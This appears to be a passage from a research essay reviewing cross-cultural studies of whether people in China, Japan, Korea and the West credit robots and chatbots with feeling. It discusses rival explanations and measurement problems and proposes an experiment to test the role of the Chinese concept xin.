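Whether these results count against the argument depends partly on whether it should apply to Japan and Korea. The Korean *maeum*, like the Japanese *kokoro*, covers much of what English speakers divide between heart and mind. Scholars in both countries also studied the Confucian classics for centuries. If having such a word and a Confucian tradition is enough to produce the effect, it should appear in Japan and Korea as well as in China.

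But neither the Japanese *kokoro* nor the Korean *maeum* is an exact equivalent of *xin*. *Xin* can refer to the bodily heart, which Japanese and Korean speakers normally call *shinzō* and *simjang*. Both languages also describe a smart person as having a good head (*atama* in Japanese, *meori* in Korean) and a warm-hearted person as having a warm *kokoro* or *maeum*. A Japanese or Korean respondent could therefore call a chatbot intelligent without thinking of *kokoro* or *maeum*, just as a Chinese speaker can discuss artificial intelligence without mentioning *xin*.

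The wording of a survey may matter even more. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) compared 153 people from Korea and Japan with 160 from Germany and the United States. Participants rated how well mental and mechanical descriptions fitted the behavior of iCub, a humanoid robot, in scenes of everyday activities. They also rated how close the robot was to a human and its capacity for emotion, thought and intention.

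Western participants with more animistic beliefs tended to place the robot closer to humans, while East Asian participants with such beliefs tended to explain its behavior in mental terms. Spatola and colleagues therefore suggest that Westerners may take the question of whether a robot has a mind to be about how human it is, and East Asians may take it to be about whether the robot can think and have emotions.

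If so, the ten-country experiment may have underestimated how much thought and feeling Japanese and Korean participants attribute to machines, because they could believe that a chatbot thinks and feels while regarding it as quite unlike a human. But this suggestion goes well beyond the data. Animistic beliefs explained only about 12 percent of the variation in how far East Asian participants used mental descriptions, and a similar share of the variation in how human the robot seemed to Westerners. The researchers also compared how the ratings were related in each group, not how much emotion each group attributed to the robot.

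Japan and Korea are fair tests of the broad claim that a word joining heart and mind leads people to credit machines with feeling, but they are less suitable for testing claims about *xin* in particular. Someone defending the claim could restrict it to Chinese speakers, but would then need to explain what *xin* has that *kokoro* and *maeum* lack, and could no longer cite the favorable Japanese results in the study by Folk, Wu and Heine.

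### The missing comparison

*Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* reports a survey of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI's agency, experience and consciousness. Participants who credited AI with more experience were more likely to regard it as conscious now, but agency better predicted whether they expected it to become conscious in the future. The link between agency and expected future consciousness resembles the inference from thinking to feeling, and it appeared in a sample with no East Asian country. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* extends the earlier American research on ChatGPT's consciousness to 1,736 people in Poland.

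The most promising survey that does include China asked about different qualities. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) studied fears about AI in jobs such as doctor, judge and caregiver. According to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, more than 10,000 people in countries including China, Japan and the United States assessed AI's potential to replicate eight traits, among them intelligence and competence as well as warmth and sincerity.

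Comparing these ratings across countries could show whether Chinese participants who consider AI intelligent are also more likely to consider it warm. But participants were asked what AI has the potential to do, and a person may believe that an AI caregiver could act warmly towards a patient without believing that any AI feels affection.

Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, tested how a robot's physical and mental likeness to humans affects people's comfort with it in the United States and Japan. Kamide also compared the two countries and found that many features of a robot affected Americans' comfort, but only a few affected Japanese respondents' comfort. Such studies can help designers, but being comfortable with a robot doesn't mean that a person thinks it feels.

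No published study appears to have asked people in mainland China and a Western country the same questions about the agency and experience of a current AI system. The closest comparison is still the one from 2008, which was about robots in general.

| Study | Countries | What it measured | Bearing on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslam and colleagues | Australia, China, Italy | Mental capacities of robots, including emotion | Against a strong version: the gap exists in China, though perhaps a smaller one |
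| Li and colleagues | China, US | Warmth, competence and human-likeness of a robot | Indirect support: more warmth in China, equal competence |
| Folk, Wu and Heine | Canada; China, Japan, US | Anthropomorphism and openness to chatbots | Indirect support: both higher in China than in the US |
| Liu and colleagues | China, US | Words associated with chatbots and assistants | Unclear: less warmth in China overall, but more for some types |
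| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Ten countries, without China | Human-likeness after a live conversation | Weakly against: Japan and South Korea clustered with the US and Germany |
| Spatola and colleagues | Germany, Japan, Korea, US | How beliefs relate to judgments of a robot's mind | Neutral: the same question may mean different things |

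## Other explanations of cultural differences, and a test that would separate them

Dreksler and colleagues cite three earlier studies which suggest that people in countries such as China and Japan attribute more mind to machines than people in countries such as the United States and Germany do. Even if this difference is real and extends to feeling, the concept of xin is only one possible explanation. Several others do not require anyone to believe that thinking involves feeling.

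Researchers could separate the explanations by asking about simple objects as well as capable machines. The argument about xin does not cover toasters, so if Chinese respondents also credit toasters with more feeling than other respondents do, a more general tendency probably explains the difference.

### Animism and human-centeredness

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) offer a historical explanation in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. Early societies in both East and West may have believed that spirits animate the natural world. Buddhism and Shinto continued to emphasize that humans live alongside such spirits or forces, while Western thinkers came to treat humans as exceptional, and medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being" from rocks up to God. Yam and colleagues argue that a robot fits easily into a world where many things have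 spirits, whereas people who set humans apart are more likely to see it as an alien or a rival.

A spirit of this kind does not depend on intelligence. Animism should therefore raise ratings of feeling for toasters and chatbots alike, and making a chatbot more intelligent should not widen the difference between countries.

Ratings of robots by 201 Americans and 202 Japanese people fit this explanation quite well. Castelo and Sarvary asked them how far robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness, on scales from 0 to 10. The Japanese averages were higher by 2.2 points for a soul, 1.9 for consciousness and only 0.7 for a mind. If animism were the cause, we would expect the largest difference to be for the soul. But the participants did not rate simpler objects, such as toasters, so the result does not show whether similar differences would appear for those.

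A larger survey did ask about simpler objects, and its results give less support to animism as an explanation. Ikari, Sato and colleagues, in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, questioned 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants judged 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot, for example by shooting at it with a pellet gun or shouting at it about its cooking. Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable, by 0.54 standard deviations. But the two countries did not differ significantly in animistic habits, such as pitying a possession when throwing it away, or in anthropomorphism, which the researchers measured by asking, among other things, whether television sets experience emotions and whether cars have free will.

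Japanese participants objected more to harming robots, even though they did not see more mind in things generally. But within Japan, people with more animistic and anthropomorphic views objected more to the mistreatment, while in the United States such people objected slightly less. The same belief may have different consequences in different cultures, and comparing average levels of animism would not reveal this.

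Ikari and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries mainly to anthropocentrism, the belief that humans matter most. They measured it by asking whether people agreed, for example, that humans are without doubt the most advanced form of life on earth. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, and among Americans, those who scored one standard deviation higher objected about 0.22 standard deviations less to harming robots. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.22 gives about 0.07, a small part of the 0.54 difference between the countries. Religious belief made little difference once the researchers accounted for these values.

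Human-centeredness is nonetheless a serious rival to the argument about xin, because it can predict the same pattern. A machine that proves theorems might threaten people's sense that humans are special in a way that a toaster does not. As machines improve, Americans could therefore become more reluctant to credit them with feeling. Ratings of feeling would then rise more slowly in the United States than in China, even if nobody in either country believed that thinking requires feeling.

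Yam and colleagues also have to explain how old traditions could still influence people in secular societies. They cite research in China which found that people from rice-farming regions still think differently from people from wheat-farming regions. This makes a lasting influence more plausible, but the same analogy would equally support the premise that the traditional concept of xin still influences people today.

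### Exposure to robots

People may also credit machines with more feeling because they have encountered friendlier ones in life or fiction. Yam and colleagues contrast Doraemon, a robotic cat who lives with a Japanese family and helps their son, with the killer cyborg in *The Terminator*. They add that South Korea, Singapore and Japan have the highest robot densities, and that density grew by more than 400 percent in China between 2015 and 2020, compared with less than 45 percent in the United States.

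If exposure is the cause, the difference between countries should depend on the kind of machine. It should be large for a type of robot that is common in one country and rare in the other, and small for toasters, which are familiar in both. A machine that nobody has seen before should produce a difference only if it reminds people of familiar ones.

The evidence that exposure to robots and AI explains the cultural differences is mixed. Yam and colleagues describe research in which Japanese students who had seen real robots had less negative attitudes toward them than those who had not. But contact also teaches people what robots cannot do. In Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, Japanese participants reported seeing robots in the media less often than Americans did, yet considered robots more lifelike. Ikari and colleagues found no difference in exposure between the two countries, and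 in both, people with more exposure objected less to harming robots. In the ten-country chatbot experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people who had used AI a lot and people who had used it little did not differ significantly in how humanlike they found the chatbot.

Most of these results concern attitudes or human-likeness, so they do not rule out an effect on ratings of feeling. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested.

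### A self connected to its surroundings

Cultural psychologists have long distinguished two ways people understand themselves. People with an "independent" view see themselves as separate individuals who act on the world. People with an "interdependent" view see themselves as connected to other people and their surroundings, which also act on them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* that people with an interdependent view will be more comfortable with an AI that has a life of its own.

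They began with a pilot study of 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants chose among seven pictures to show how much people should influence their environment, and how much it should influence them. Chinese participants gave the environment more influence than either American group did.

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about a future AI that does one of six jobs, such as managing a home or monitoring endangered species. Chinese participants rated feeling connected to the AI as more important than European Americans did, with averages of 3.81 and 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated control over the AI as less important than European Americans did, with averages of 3.72 and 4.21.

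Participants then described their ideal AI by choosing one option from each of nine pairs. The averages imply that 82 percent of the Chinese participants and 24 percent of the European Americans preferred an AI with feelings and emotions to one without. This is a very large difference, but people can want an AI with feelings without believing that one exists.

The other answers suggest the preference was not specific to feeling. Chinese participants were also much more likely to prefer an AI that has autonomy (76 percent compared with 28) and one that behaves differently in different situations (89 percent compared with 33). A tradition of xin also cannot explain why 44 percent of African Americans wanted an AI with feelings, nearly twice the share of European Americans. Ge and colleagues had expected African Americans to fall between the other two groups because earlier research suggests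 that they combine both views of the self.

The link to the self is still indirect because different people took part in the two studies. The results do not show that the individuals with the most interdependent views were the ones who wanted an AI with feelings. The two groups also answered in different languages, the Chinese participants in Chinese and the Americans in English.

If an interdependent view did affect what people believe about machines, it should also affect their beliefs about other things around them, such as a house or a car. It should also raise ratings of both autonomy and feeling, so the agency–experience gap might not narrow. The table compares the explanations' predictions for ratings of feeling.

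| Explanation | Simple objects | Capable machines | When a machine's thinking improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Higher in East Asia | Higher by about as much | Similar rise everywhere |
| Exposure to robots | Little difference | Higher where that kind of machine is familiar | Similar rise everywhere |
| Interdependent self | Higher in East Asia, mainly for things people live with | Higher, along with autonomy | Similar rise everywhere |
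| Human-centeredness | Little difference | Lower in the West | Smaller rise in the West |
| Concept of xin | Little difference | Higher in China | Larger rise among people who believe that thinking requires feeling |

### When the same rating means different things

Average ratings can also differ between countries even if people hold the same beliefs, for example because they use rating scales differently. Suppose an American who is sure that a robot feels nothing gives it a 1 out of 7. A Chinese respondent is just as sure but gives it a 2, because she avoids the ends of scales. A researcher who looked only at the robot's ratings would conclude that she credits it with more feeling than the American does.

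Ratings of a rock and an adult human would help reveal a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Someone with this habit will give the rock a 2 and the human a 6. An animist may also give the rock a 2, but has no reason to give the human less than 7.

Translation is a harder problem. In the survey by Ikari and colleagues, the English version asked to what extent the average computer has "a mind of its own", while the Japanese version asked whether it has *kokoro*, the counterpart of xin. An American might say yes about a computer that keeps crashing, while a Japanese respondent could think the question was whether the computer has a heart. A Chinese translator would similarly have to choose a word for "feeling". *Ganjue* includes physical sensation, so a robot with a temperature sensor might seem to have some, whereas *ganqing* suggests emotion or affection.

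Careful translators can reduce such differences but not remove them. Li, Fitrianie and colleagues (2023), in *Mandarin Chinese translation of the Artificial-Social-Agent questionnaire instrument for evaluating human-agent interaction*, translated 90 statements about robots, chatbots and similar agents from English into Mandarin. When bilingual people first rated a robot in both languages, their answers did not agree closely enough for 42 of the statements. After several rounds of revision, 242 native Mandarin speakers who were fluent in English each watched a short video of one of 14 agents, including Siri and a robot dog, and rated it in both languages from −3 to 3.

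Eleven of the 90 statements still produced different ratings in the two languages. For example, when answering in Chinese, participants disagreed more strongly that an agent was boring, by about 0.7 points, and were less willing to call it a social entity, by about 0.3 points. But their ratings of whether the agent was emotionless differed by only about 0.01 points. Translation therefore doesn't have to distort questions about emotion, at least when researchers word them this carefully.

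Li, Fitrianie and colleagues also compared these bilinguals' English answers with those of an international sample who had rated the same agents in English. The two groups' ratings differed on several qualities, including how sociable and enjoyable the agents seemed, but did not clearly differ on the agents' emotional intelligence. This is weak evidence against the idea that Chinese people see more emotion in machines. However, the recruitment platform did not operate in China, so the bilinguals may have been unusually familiar with Western ways of thinking.

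### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance across two groups if people who hold the same view give the same rating on average, whichever group they belong to. A simple formula shows what this requires. Let F be the amount of feeling that a person privately credits a machine with, and let her rating be

rating = a + b × F.

Here a is the rating someone gives when she credits the machine with no feeling, and b is how many points her rating rises for each extra unit of F. The question is invariant if both a and b are the same in the two countries.

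Suppose a is 1.0 for the English version of a question and 1.7 for the Chinese version, perhaps because the Chinese word for "feeling" is broader, and b is 0.5 for both. If Americans and Chinese people all credit a machine with one unit of feeling, the Americans will rate it 1.5 and the Chinese 2.2, a difference that comes entirely from the question.

Now suppose that engineers improve the machine and F rises to 1.4 in both countries. The ratings become 1.7 and 2.4. Both have risen by 0.2, because a cancels out when each country's old rating is subtracted from its new one. Comparing how much ratings rise in two countries is therefore safer than comparing the ratings themselves.

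Comparing the rises still requires b to be the same in both versions. If b were 2.5 in the Chinese version, the same change in F would raise Chinese ratings by a full point. This error would be easier to detect, because Chinese ratings of frogs, babies and other beings would also be much more spread out than American ones.

Researchers can check for invariance by asking several questions about each capacity. They test whether the same questions group together in both countries, then whether the values of b match, and finally whether the values of a match. *Psychological anthropomorphism of robots* reports that ratings from 1,200 Japanese people confirmed the expected grouping of mind-perception questions, but a and b could still differ from their values in English. In *The Awareness Attribution Scale*, Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) tested an Italian version of a scale that measures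 how much awareness people attribute to robots. A comparison of Chinese and American ratings would need similar work on questions about feeling.

### An experiment that could decide

The most informative experiment would vary how well a machine seems to think while keeping its display of emotion the same. It would need Chinese and Western participants of similar age, education and experience with AI. It should also measure loneliness, since Dreksler and colleagues note that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphize, and Castelo and Sarvary's Japanese participants were lonelier than the Americans.

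All participants could watch the same proof of a geometry theorem appear on a screen and hear the same neutral voice. Half, chosen at random, would learn that the program had copied the proof from a stored list. The others would learn that it had worked out the proof itself and could solve problems it had never seen. Any difference between the two groups' ratings must then come from what they believe about the program's thinking. The description should not mention curiosity or wishes, because these may have led Americans to credit the fictional assistant Corion with feeling in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

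Participants would first say how far they agree with statements such as "A being that felt nothing could not really think." These statements should not mention machines, because agreement might then reflect what people already believe about AI. A few weeks later, participants would rate how well the program thinks and, separately, how much it feels emotions such as joy and fear. They would also rate a toaster, a rock and an adult human.

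The table shows invented average ratings of feeling, on a scale from 1 to 7. It includes two possible results for the Chinese participants.

| Participants | Copied the proof | Worked it out | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Chinese, if only the level differs | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Chinese, if the rise also differs | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If Chinese ratings went from 2.2 to 2.4, the Chinese participants would credit both versions with more feeling than the Western participants do, but they would respond to better thinking in the same way. Animism or a difference in translation could produce this result, and it would not support the argument about xin.

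A rise from 2.0 to 3.0 would support the unified-concept explanation much more strongly, provided that ratings of the program's thinking rose by similar amounts in both countries. If the Chinese participants were simply more impressed by the proof, they might raise their ratings of feeling by more without having a different concept of mind.

The researchers would then have to check whether the belief that thinking requires feeling accounts for the larger rise. Suppose 90 percent of the Chinese participants and 10 percent of the Western participants hold this belief. In both groups, ratings rise by 1.1 points among those who hold it and by 0.1 among those who do not. The average rise is then 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 in China and 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.2 in the West. In this example, the groups differ only because the belief is more common among the Chinese participants.

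But if ratings rise by a full point among Chinese participants whether or not they hold the belief, the belief would not explain the rise, even though the result would match the prediction based on xin. Western participants might instead be resisting a machine that threatens human uniqueness. The researchers could examine this by also measuring human-centeredness.

Even the favorable result would leave some doubt, because the researchers would not have assigned the belief at random, and people who hold it may differ in other ways. They could reduce this doubt by having some participants first read an essay arguing that thought requires emotion. If the essay made ratings of feeling rise more steeply, the belief itself would probably be responsible. The researchers would also need to track ratings of thought because, according to the coupling model, people who are surer that machines do not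 feel will mostly lower those ratings instead of raising their ratings of feeling.

To test whether the Chinese language itself matters, the researchers could randomly assign Chinese–English bilinguals to do the whole experiment in one language or the other. If the Chinese version only raised all the ratings by a similar amount, the likely cause would be translation. If working out the proof raised the program's ratings for feeling more in Chinese than in English, Chinese words might be prompting people to use a joined concept of heart and mind. Using *xiang* for "think" in some Chinese versions and the narrower *sikao* in others could test this further. If language made no difference, bilinguals might still have such a concept and use it in both languages.

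If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the experiment would need about 110 people in each of the four groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points between the two rises, and nearly 1,800 in each group to detect a difference of 0.2. Most existing comparisons are far smaller. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and concluded that low statistical power and inconsistent methods make the findings hard to generalize. One of those studies had 36 Chinese participants and another had 29.

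No one appears to have published such an experiment. Castelo and Sarvary came close, but they varied a robot's emotional ability rather than its ability to think. They described the robot, Pepper, as either able or unable to understand and express emotions, and measured how comfortable people felt with it. The emotional description lowered Americans' comfort from 6.8 to 5.9 out of 10 and raised Japanese participants' comfort from 5.0 to 5.6. This shows that the two groups react differently to a machine they believe is emotional, but not what would lead them to believe it.

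Other studies have each used part of this design. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared several countries but varied the chatbot's style, not its ability. The Corion experiments changed what people believed about a machine's abilities, but all the participants were American. Folk, Wu and Heine traced part of a cultural difference to anthropomorphism but did not measure whether people believe that thinking requires feeling. In a 2026 review, Comșa still lists the influence of culture on perceived AI consciousness among the questions that need more research.
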